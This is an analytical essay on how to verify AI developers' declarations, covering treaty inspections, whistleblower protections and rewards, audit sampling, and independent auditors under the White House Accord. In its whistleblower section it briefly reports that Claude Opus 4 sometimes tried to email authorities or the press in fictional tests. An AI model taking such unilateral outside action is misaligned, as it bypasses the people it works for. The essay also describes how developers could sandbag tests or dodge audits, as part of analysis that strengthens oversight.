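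In the early 1930s Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they would have shown how little war material it had. It had still joined naval treaties, because anyone could count battleships from outside the shipyard. The largest AI data centres are also visible from outside, since satellites can see their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but it is much harder to observe what the computers inside are doing.

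Managed access would probably solve this problem at a data centre that holds a model's weights (its parameters) if the inspectors only want to count chips. They can walk along the racks with the screens switched off and their phones left outside. But to find out what the chips have been computing, they need logs, training code or the model itself, which are the owner's most valuable secrets. A chemical plant can log off its computers during an inspection because the evidence is in the pipes and drains, but most of the evidence in a data centre is on the computers.

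A leak would also be more serious for AI than for missiles. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte and fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Someone who copied them would have the whole model, while a spy who stole a missile's blueprints would still need a factory to build the missile.

Inspectors could instead run an agreed test that reveals only a yes or no, much as the sensor at Votkinsk did. But either the inspectors would have to trust the owner's machines or the owner would have to trust a device supplied by its rival. Managed access alone does not solve this problem, though technical checks inside data centres may reduce it for training runs.

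A neutral inspectorate could help by telling each side only whether the other was complying. Coe and Vaynman accept this in principle but point out that both sides would have to believe the inspectorate was impartial and free of spies. Iraq had good reason to doubt that its inspectors were free of spies.

### Challenge inspections in a draft treaty on superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for those above 10²² FLOP. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Challenge inspections are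 mainly a way to look for chips and training runs outside those facilities. Scher and colleagues modelled them on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but changed some important rules:

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Any member state | Any member state; the Executive Council can also act on its own analysts' findings |
| Who can stop it | 31 of 41 council members, without the accused | Either the United States or China |
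| Time before entry | Up to about five days | 24 hours |
| Who picks the inspectors | The Director-General | Both the accuser and the accused must approve them |
| Yearly limit | None | 20 in any one country |

At first the council would consist only of the United States and China, and an inspection would need the consent of both, so each could block any inspection of itself. The procedure might still deter a third country that neither wanted to protect. Vetoing an inspection would look suspicious, and each government would still have its own intelligence services and the monitoring of declared facilities to check on the other. Neither would be likely to sign without a veto, but the draft could have stayed closer to the convention by barring the accused state from the vote.

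The draft tries to protect secrets by allowing inspectors to pass on only what is relevant to the treaty, and by letting sensitive sites rely more on automated checks and less on foreign visitors. But the treaty's technical staff must give Washington and Beijing everything they receive, without filtering it, so they could not be the discreet third party that Coe and Vaynman describe. The draft also allows members, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb data centres that are being used to build superintelligence. Inspectors who learn where a building's power and cooling come in also learn how to disable it. A government that fears an attack would therefore have a reason to keep inspectors out even if it were complying, as Iraq did.

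Finding more than 16 H100s' worth of chips in an undeclared building would prove a violation, because the draft prohibits this whatever the chips were doing. An inspector can check by looking at the racks, the cooling and the chips' labels, with little need to read anything on the computers. This is the best feature of the design, since it is easier to check what hardware is present than what it has computed.

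Inspectors would find it much harder to establish what the chips had been used for. Scher and colleagues calculate that 10,000 H100s could reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours, and 1,000 of them in about 12 days. A run on the larger cluster could therefore be nearly over by the end of the 24-hour wait before inspectors enter. During that wait, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site, which would make it hard to remove the chips. But the draft's inspection clause does not mention data connections. The operator could send a one-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second link in under 15 minutes and then erase the disks. An inspector who found no model would not know whether there had ever been one. Even if the model were still there, testing what it could do would take days or weeks.

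A competent technician can count chips, but an inspector who reconstructs training runs needs skills that AI companies also want to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers at leading AI developers at $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced people because it makes its inspectors leave after seven years. AI inspectors' knowledge would go out of date in less time, so some turnover might be useful, but a former inspector who joined a developer would take rivals' secrets along. Under the draft, both the accuser and the accused must approve each inspector, so either could reject the best-qualified people for having worked for the other side's companies.

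An inspectorate of 100 specialists paid $1 million each would spend $100 million a year on salaries alone, more than the OPCW's annual budget of €83 million. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported in November that a quarter of the OPCW's budget was missing, largely because the United States had not paid its share. The draft AI treaty would rely on contributions from the members of its Executive Council, so the United States or China could weaken the inspectorate by paying late.

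## When do insiders expose false reports?

Inspectors do best when they have a lead. If an AI developer files a false declaration, the best lead may come from an employee who knows both what the company reported and what really happened. Lawmakers can encourage such employees to come forward by forbidding retaliation, providing a secure channel to someone with the power to act, and paying a reward.

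Insiders are more likely to expose false reports when they have legal protection, an independent channel for reporting, and a reward. An engineer whom the company can't legally fire may still stay silent if the only person to tell is the manager who signed the declaration. A hotline is of little use to someone who expects that calling it will end their career. Even an informant with both protection and a hotline gains nothing from months of interviews with investigators if there is no reward.

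AI staff can have a lot to lose. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Refusing put nearly $2 million in shares that Kokotajlo had already earned at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had offered little protection.

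### How American agencies pay informants

The False Claims Act dates from the American Civil War, when contractors were cheating the Union army. It lets a private person sue a company on the government's behalf for cheating the government. The informant files the suit in secret, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. A company that loses pays three times the damage plus penalties, and the informant typically gets 15 to 30 per cent. If a hospital chain overcharged the government by $10 million and had to pay $30 million, an informant with a 20 per cent share would receive $6 million.

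The False Claims Act brought in a record $6.8 billion-plus in the year to September 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. More than $5.3 billion came from informants' suits. Informants filed 1,297 new suits, up from the previous record of 980 a year earlier. They received less than the usual percentages suggest. Paul Hastings' *DOJ Reports Historic False Claims Act Recovery in Fiscal Year 2025* puts their awards at about $330 million, or 6 per cent of the recoveries from their suits. Timing probably explains part of the gap, because a court can announce a judgment long before anyone collects the money.

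The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, runs a different kind of programme, in which informants send tips and the agency takes any legal action. If original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC must pay the informants 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records awards of more than $60 million to 48 people. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports 65 awards worth more than $158 million in the following year.

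The SEC may still pay whistleblowers who delayed reporting or took part in the misconduct, but it pays them less. In 2025, it reduced eight awards for delay and four for involvement. This matters for false declarations because the people who can prove that a declaration is false may have helped write it.

Rewards of this kind depend on the regulator's willingness to punish, because fewer cases leave less money to share. One informant in 2025 saved SEC staff a great deal of time but got nothing, because the agency had collected no money in the case. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC's enforcement actions fell to 348 in the year to September 2026, with about $1.1 billion in monetary relief.

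The False Claims Act also faces a constitutional challenge. A federal appeals court rejected one argument against informants' suits on 1 September 2026. According to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*, the court sent other arguments back to the lower court, and two more appeals courts are considering similar cases.

### Do rewards expose more fraud?

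The best-known evidence is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), a study of 216 alleged frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills and informants can therefore claim rewards under the False Claims Act, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries.

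Rewards may not explain the whole difference. Only a small part of the sample came from healthcare. Healthcare employees also include doctors and nurses, who have professional duties to patients and can see when a bill doesn't match a treatment. And the sample contains only exposed frauds, so we can't tell from it what share of all frauds employees reveal. Still, a threefold difference is large, and it fits a later pattern within healthcare. Health Imaging's *Whistleblowers helped DoJ collect nearly $10B in healthcare fraud cases* describes a study of 379 cases, which found that informants started 90 per cent of new enforcement actions by 2005. Three quarters of the informants worked for the organisation they accused.

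Dyck and colleagues also found that in 82 per cent of cases where employees gave their names, the employees said that their company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

A reward programme has to spend a lot of time sorting claims. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in 2025, and two people sent some 12,000 of them. It denied awards to 275 people and barred five claimants from the programme, which it can do to anyone who files three or more frivolous claims. Companies often object that rewards invite weak claims, but these figures don't show that, since people also send weak claims to regulators that don't pay for them.

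Nguyen and Perez (2018) tested the objection more directly by comparing American states with different rewards for exposing fraud against Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Higher rewards did not lead to more suits or change the quality of the cases. This counts against the fear that bigger rewards bring a flood of bad claims, but also against the hope that they bring more good ones. The result can still be consistent with the findings of Dyck and colleagues, because a federal reward was already available in every state, and adding to an existing reward may do much less than introducing one.

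An AI regulator would probably receive fewer tips than the SEC does. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. If one in a hundred sent a tip each year, the regulator would receive about 50, plus any from outsiders.

### What can AI staff report at the end of 2026?

California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that train the largest models, according to the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which described the bill shortly before it passed. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's disclosure rules, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also let them report anonymously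 inside the company and tell them every month what the company has done about the report.

SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a safety tester who exposes one is protected even if the statement breaks no other law. An engineer outside the safety team has to rely on an older California statute, which protects any employee who reports a violation of any law to the government or within the company. Because SB 53 makes some false statements illegal, the older statute now protects any employee who reports them.

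An earlier version of SB 53 also protected contractors, but legislators removed that protection. A contractor hired for three months to test a model may know more about its true abilities than most permanent staff.

SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, certain serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a hypothetical company that finds its model can help terrorists build and use conventional explosives, then publishes false test results. LawAI wrote this about an earlier draft of the bill, but an employee who exposed the lie would still have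 no clear protection under SB 53.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would add federal protection for employees and independent contractors who report a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. They could report to a manager, a regulator, the attorney general or Congress. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back, twice the lost pay and other damages. Luskin points out in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that the bill offers no reward. It had not become law by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues wrote that its best chance was a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill, proposed in June.

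In July 2026 two research and advocacy groups that support the bill published an analysis of its gaps, by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Several of these gaps would affect false capability reports:

- Many developers let outside organisations test their models before release. Those organisations' employees can see when a developer publishes only the flattering results or sets up a test so that the model will do badly. The bill doesn't clearly cover them, because they work for the testing organisation and not for the developer.
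- An employee could not rely on the bill when reporting a breach of state law, though states have passed most of the AI rules that a false report might break.
- A company could answer a report of danger by pointing to some response, however superficial, and arguing that it was appropriate.
- Shares make up 44 to 57 per cent of an Anthropic engineer's pay, which has a median of about $557,000 a year in self-reported data. The bill promises double back pay without saying whether this includes shares that the employee hasn't yet earned.
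- Many AI researchers in the United States hold visas that depend on their employer, so they could lose the right to stay in the country along with the job.

The first gap also appeared in the law Congress passed after the Enron scandal to protect employees who reported fraud at publicly traded companies. Gitau and colleagues recount that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress and the Supreme Court later widened the coverage.

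Confidentiality agreements deter employees from speaking out even when a court wouldn't enforce them, because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable. The bill would make such agreements unenforceable against an informant who has already spoken. An SEC rule goes further and makes it an offence to obstruct people from contacting the agency, including by contract. Sayidali and colleagues note that the SEC brought a record number of cases under this rule in 2024, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty.

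In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports about breaches of the AI Act. The Act extends EU whistleblower protections to people who report such breaches, including contractors and suppliers' staff. But European courts can do little for an engineer fired in San Francisco.

Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed rewarding people who report chip smuggling in a 2025 bill. Under their Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, the Commerce Department would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines from illegal exports. This could draw reports from shippers, dealers and data-centre technicians, who are well placed to notice undeclared compute, meaning chips or data centres that nobody has reported.

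The laws and proposals differ in whether they would cover a false capability report that broke no other law:

| Law or proposal | Would it cover the report? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes for safety employees, if the report concerns catastrophic risk | None |
| Older California statute | No, some law must forbid the false report | None |
| S.1792 (a bill) | Only if the report is part of a failure to deal with a substantial danger | None |
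| EU channel | Only if the false report breaches the AI Act | None |
| SEC programme | No, it must break securities law, for example by misleading investors | 10–30% |
| False Claims Act | No, it must cheat the government of money | 15–30% |
| Chip-export proposal | No | 10–30% |

Existing rewards are for exposing lies that cost investors or the government money. An employee might become rich by showing that a company raised funds by overstating its model's abilities, but would get nothing for showing that the company hid a dangerous ability from a regulator, unless the lie also misled investors or helped sell the model to the government.

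California couldn't fix this just by copying the SEC's percentages. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so even a 30 per cent share would be only $300,000, about six and a half months' pay for the typical Anthropic engineer. To pay informants properly, a state would need much larger fines or a separate fund.

### How defectors exposed the Soviet germ weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned germ weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union had signed it, but was secretly expanding its own programme behind Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and Soviet doctors later persuaded some American scientists of this. From 1987 the convention's members exchanged yearly declarations about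 their laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but the Soviet declarations left out the weapons programme.

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France. Western intelligence agencies had suspected a Soviet biological weapons programme, but Pasechnik described one far larger than they had imagined. Britain and the United States complained to Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and Soviet officials denied everything. When British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, their hosts had cleaned up the sites and gave evasive answers. The visitors left more suspicious but without proof. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the programme in 1992. That year Biopreparat's deputy head, Ken Alibek, left for the United States and gave a fuller account.

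The treaty had been in force for more than 14 years when a senior insider, Pasechnik, came forward. Moscow admitted the truth over two years later, after a change of government. Pasechnik had protection and a channel for reporting what he knew, but nobody he reported to could make the Soviet Union open its laboratories.

Alibek later put the programme's staff at about 60,000. Most of them knew only their own small part, and speaking out could mean prison or worse. Alibek also recalled believing that the Americans had a secret programme. AI researchers who think a rival country is cheating could similarly persuade themselves that their own government's false declaration is only a sensible precaution.

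### Asylum and payment

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would protect anyone, including contractors, suppliers and officials, who in good faith reports a secret AI project or a false declaration. Members would have to offer these people and their families asylum and help them travel safely, and a government that punished them would be breaking the treaty. Unlike most of the laws above, the draft explicitly protects people who report a false declaration even if the lie broke no other rule.

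Offering asylum to insiders has precedents. A 1949 American law let the CIA bring in up to 100 people a year, plus their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to Soviet weapons scientists. But asylum helps only people who can leave their country. A government running a secret project can take away its researchers' passports, and it may be able to punish relatives who stay behind.

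Scher and colleagues are less sure about paying researchers. They suggest that states could offer financial incentives, but warn that this may look like paying citizens to defect from their own countries. One practical risk is that if Washington pays Chinese engineers for information, Beijing can treat every engineer who talks to an inspector as an American spy, and Washington can do the same if Beijing pays American engineers. Honest states might then refuse to let inspectors interview researchers.

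Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the project to build the first atomic bomb, suggested answering part of the objection by having each member of a disarmament treaty pass a law that made reporting violations a right and a duty of its citizens. A researcher who went to the treaty's inspectors would then be obeying national law. Payment would also look less like espionage if it came from a common fund, at a rate every member had agreed in advance, after the inspectors had confirmed the report. A government that had decided to cheat could still call the researcher a traitor, but it would find it harder to convince anyone else.

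Asylum can also reward informants who invent claims. Around 2000 an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who was seeking asylum in Germany, told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile germ weapons factories. American officials used the story to argue for the 2003 invasion, and the engineer later admitted making it up. A treaty inspectorate would therefore need physical evidence before it accused a state. An AI defector could supply some of that evidence, such as a data centre's address, a purchase order or a copy of the training logs.

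### How many people have to know?

Suppose n people know a declaration is false, and each independently has a chance q of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| People who know | q = 0.1% | q = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 18% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 500 | 39% | 99% |

In the earlier example of a $200 million gain and a $1 billion penalty, lying stopped being profitable once the detection probability passed 17 per cent. If a penalty always followed when at least one person reported, 19 people with a 1 per cent chance each of reporting would be enough to make lying unprofitable. If it followed only half the time, it would take 41. When each person's chance of reporting, q, is small, doubling it has almost the same effect as doubling the number of people who know. Rewards and protection therefore matter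 most when a developer can't avoid telling many people but few of them are willing to talk.

Nobody has measured q for AI staff. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. The two companies employed several thousand people, which suggests a figure of a few tenths of a per cent. Signing a letter with colleagues, however, takes less courage than exposing a specific lie. The Soviet figure was far lower. If 3,000 of Alibek's 60,000 colleagues understood what they were part of, one exposure in 14 years is about 0.002 per cent per person per year.

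The formula also assumes that people decide independently, which they rarely do. A developer can choose loyal people for a sensitive job, and each of them may wait for someone else to speak up.

It is hard to limit knowledge of a large training run to a few people. Scher and colleagues count 470 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and 199 authors on DeepSeek's V3 paper. With 199 witnesses, the chance of a report within a year ranges from 18 to 86 per cent across the two columns above. Faking test results takes far fewer accomplices, since perhaps five people know how hard the testers tried.

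Witnesses also have to know what the company declared. When a developer publishes its test results, everyone who worked on the model can compare them with what they saw. But SB 53 keeps the summaries of risks from internal use confidential, so an engineer who knows how the company uses its model may never learn that it told the state something else. Regulators could keep these summaries from the public but show them to the staff whose work they describe.

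Automating AI research would probably leave fewer human witnesses. If AI agents run the tests and draft the report, a job that once took 20 people may take four. If each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing a false report within a year, the chance that at least one does so falls from 18 per cent to 4 per cent. Each remaining person might know more, though, and could copy the agents' logs, which are better evidence than a colleague's memory.

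AI agents might also report a lie. Anthropic said in 2025 that its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes tried to email the authorities or the press about serious wrongdoing in tests with fictional companies. But a developer that planned to lie could train its agents not to do this, or give them no way to send messages outside the company.

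## How many reports must be audited, and who should choose the auditor?

Insiders may never come forward, so a regulator also needs checks that it can start itself. It doesn't have the resources to check everything, since a large developer may run thousands of computing jobs a year, most of them small experiments. Audit sampling means checking a random part of the declarations, so the developer must expect a check on any of them. IAEA inspectors sample containers of nuclear material this way, and their formula works just as well for computing jobs.

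### How big does the sample have to be?

Suppose a developer declares N jobs, D of them falsely, and an auditor picks n at random and checks them. Each false job escapes with probability 1 − n/N, so all D escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. To keep that probability down to β, the auditor needs

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)).

For 1,000 declared jobs, this gives:

| False jobs | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one (β = 5%) | Checks for a 17% chance |
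|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 170 |
| 10 | 259 | 19 |
| 50 | 58 | 4 |

The 17 per cent is the break-even point from the earlier example. Making a lie unprofitable takes far fewer checks than being almost sure of catching it, provided the penalty is actually imposed.

The formula slightly overestimates the number of checks needed. If the checks miss one false job, all n of them fall on the other 999 jobs, so they are a little more likely to catch the next false one. Krieger and Burr show in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that an exact calculation saves at most three checks in any case that matters for nuclear safeguards. With ten false jobs, the exact calculation gives 258 checks instead of 259.

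If 5 per cent of the jobs on a list are false, an auditor who checks about 60 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false job, whether the list has 1,000 jobs or 100,000. If only one job is false, the auditor must check 95 per cent of the list to have the same chance of finding it, however large the lie.

A sensible cheat will therefore tell as few lies as possible, each as big as possible. Inspectors following an IAEA statistical manual plan for this by dividing the amount of material a cheat would want to steal by the amount in one container, and using the result as D. An auditor could do the same with computation. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. To hide that much training in declared jobs of 10²² FLOP each, a developer would have to falsify 100 of them, and 30 checks would probably expose it. The developer would need only ten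 false declarations if each job were 10²³ FLOP, and only one if it declared all the training as a single job.

The usual formula assumes that all containers hold the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines the case where amounts vary and a cheat empties as few containers as possible. This matters a great deal for AI because one training run can use more computation than thousands of experiments. The auditor should therefore check every job large enough to matter by itself and sample the rest. Suppose 12 of the 1,000 jobs used more than 10²³ FLOP. Once the auditor has checked all 12, a developer would have to misreport at least ten of the other 988 to hide 10²⁴ FLOP, and 256 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. The total is 268 checks, compared with 950 if the auditor ignored size.

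Some of these checks can be crude. An IAEA inspector may just tip a container to feel whether it weighs about the right amount, and measure only some containers precisely. If a crude check detects a lie only when at least half of a job is false, a cheat can falsify just under half of each job, but then needs 20 false jobs instead of ten. Checking 139 jobs precisely would be enough to catch the cheat.

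The figures so far assume that a check always exposes a false report, but training jobs are hard to check. If a check exposes only 60 per cent of the false jobs it covers, 259 checks have an 18 per cent chance of missing all ten, and the auditor would need 432 checks to match the original detection rate. False alarms are also a problem, because under the inspectors' formula one false item is enough to count as detection. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, an honest developer would have a 93 per cent chance of being flagged at least once in 259 checks.

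Even a sample with no false jobs doesn't prove that the developer was honest. Inspectors who check plant shipments for pests have the same problem. NAPPO, the North American plant protection organisation, explains that sampling can never prove that a pest is absent, only that infestation is below some level, with a known degree of confidence. The sample also comes from the developer's own list, so it can't include jobs on undeclared compute, which aren't on that list.

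### Random checks and suspicious cases

An auditor who has some idea which declarations are false can do better than choosing at random. Risk-based selection checks more of the declarations that look suspicious or would do the most harm if false. A declaration might look suspicious because the job used far more electricity than its declared length would explain, or because the developer has a history of errors in its own favour. ISO (2022), the international standards body, has published sampling plans that base the number of checks on how much the inspector already trusts the other side. The inspector starts with a small sample and takes a larger one only if the first results are neither very good nor very bad.

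A developer that works out what looks suspicious to the auditor can avoid being checked. For example, if the auditor checks every job above 10²³ FLOP and none below it, the developer can split a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP into eleven smaller jobs and face no checks. Every declaration therefore needs some chance of selection, however innocent it looks. An auditor with 259 checks could use 159 on suspicious jobs and draw the other 100 at random from the whole list. Even if the developer had made all ten false jobs look innocent, the random checks would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one.

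The developer should hand over its complete list before the auditor draws the sample. The auditor should preferably draw it with random numbers that neither side controls, such as the results of a public lottery. A developer that knew in advance which 259 jobs the auditor would check could put all its lies among the other 741.

Random audits can also show how common cheating is overall, whereas targeted audits show only how often people under suspicion cheat.

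### What Danish taxpayers lied about

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analysed a large experiment of this kind involving Denmark's tax authority. The researchers selected a representative sample of more than 40,000 tax filers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Some letters said that the recipient would certainly be audited, and others said that half of the recipients would be.

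Taxpayers hid almost none of the income that employers, banks and other third parties had already reported to the tax authority, probably because lying about it was pointless. But they hid roughly 40 per cent of the income that the authority could learn about only from them. Most people had little such income, so overall evasion was modest.

Audits and letters did help with self-reported income. In an earlier version of the study, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) found that people declared substantially more of it after an audit, which suggests that the audit had raised their estimate of the risk. Letters had a larger effect when they stated a higher chance of an audit. Neither measure changed how much people declared of the income that third parties reported, because there was little misreporting to correct.

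The authority did not assign the two kinds of income at random, and a plumber's cash earnings differ from a salary in other ways. Audits also miss some hidden cash, so the true gap may be wider. Still, the gap is large enough that an AI regulator should probably try to find a third party before paying for more audits.

### Who could report on an AI developer?

Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, are the best candidates for training runs. In the earlier example, a developer declared 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that had taken 1.2 × 10²⁵. On H100 chips, the declared run would take about 5.6 million chip-hours and the real one 8.3 million. If the cloud provider also sent its bill to the regulator, the regulator would see 2.7 million chip-hours that the declaration didn't account for. The developer could say it spent them on failed experiments, but then it would have to declare those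 too, and an auditor could pick one to check.

Chip makers know how many chips they sold and to whom, but not what anyone computes with them, and buyers can resell or smuggle the chips. Power companies know how much electricity a site uses. With servers and cooling, 30,000 H100s draw roughly 40 megawatts, so a site that drew this much but declared only 10,000 chips would need to explain the difference. However, electricity use doesn't show whether the chips are training models or answering customers' questions, and a data centre with its own gas turbines may not need a power company.

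Danish employers have their own reason to report wages, which they deduct from taxable profit. A cloud provider similarly records its bills in its own accounts, which it would have to falsify to help a customer lie. But Google trains its models in its own data centres, so it would be reporting on itself. Amazon, a cloud provider, has a stake in Anthropic, one of its largest AI customers. In such cases the regulator would need a separate check, perhaps a comparison of the bill with the power company's figures.

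None of these companies routinely learns what a model can do. A regulator without its own testers has to rely on auditors to check capability reports, and in most industries the audited company chooses and pays its auditor.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory picked and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their licences every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence over a false report. But a factory could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, which was often less than the cost of taking the measurements, and some auditors evidently didn't take them.

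Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system on 473 factories. For a random half of them, they made four changes over two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900, which was enough to do the work properly. Other factories paid 24,000 on average.
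- Engineering colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically ten days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. For soot and dust, auditors placed 73 per cent of factories just below the limit, but the colleges' measurements placed only 19 per cent there. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the factories under the new one, so the difference came from how auditors got their work and pay, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

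The factories' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), although a few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this figure. Almost all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of cases where a factory exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was only slightly over. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour only where a serious penalty was likely.

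Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so their results can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor could take the higher fee without doing the work if there were no rechecks, and could still attract clients by being lenient if auditors weren't assigned at random. If an auditor invents ten readings, the colleges have an 89 per cent chance of repeating at least one, but this deters only an auditor who has something to lose.

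The experiment lasted just two years, and the colleges might have colluded with the auditors if it had run longer. But it cost only about $1,300 per factory, including what the factories spent on cleaner equipment.

Repeating an AI evaluation is harder than repeating a pollution reading. The colleges could sample the same pipe with the same kind of instrument. A second AI evaluator would need the same version of the model, the same access to it and a similar effort at elicitation. The developer would therefore have to keep an unchanged copy of every model it had declared. Even then, two competent testers might get different scores, even if both were honest.

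### What the White House Accord requires

Six companies, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses it. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

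The text had no dates, but the companies and the administration agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. It must have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies only "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January, in the words of the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

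In its choice of auditor, the Accord resembles the system that failed in Gujarat:

| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's experiment | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | The factory | A random draw | The developer |
| Who pays? | The factory | A central fund | Presumably the developer |
| Who repeats the auditor's work? | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges | Nobody specified |
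| Does accuracy pay? | No | Yes, in the second year | No provision |
| What if the company fails? | Fines or closure | Fines or closure | No penalty |

The auditor also has to start before there is much to audit against, because the companies have an extra month to write their minimum standards. Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The reports go to the board committee, so regulators and the public may never see them. The auditor's task is to assess whether controls work, not to check what the company has declared. A developer could have excellent monitoring and still publish a misleading test result.

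Two people in the audit industry would probably agree with much of this criticism. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the Accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that without rules for auditors, careless firms will undercut careful ones. Their firms sell audits and could gain from rules that shut out cheaper competitors. But Gujarat's market did work as Sullivan fears, with prices so low that an honest auditor would have lost money.

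AI auditors may depend even more on their clients than Gujarat's did. An auditor with three leading developers as clients would lose a third of that business if one of them left. But an auditor with a few famous clients also has a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that this can improve audits in concentrated markets, but add that recent American history suggests reputation isn't enough without oversight. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress set up a body that decides who may audit public companies and can investigate and fine auditors. Congress did not require companies to change auditors regularly, though three former heads of the SEC had recommended it. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

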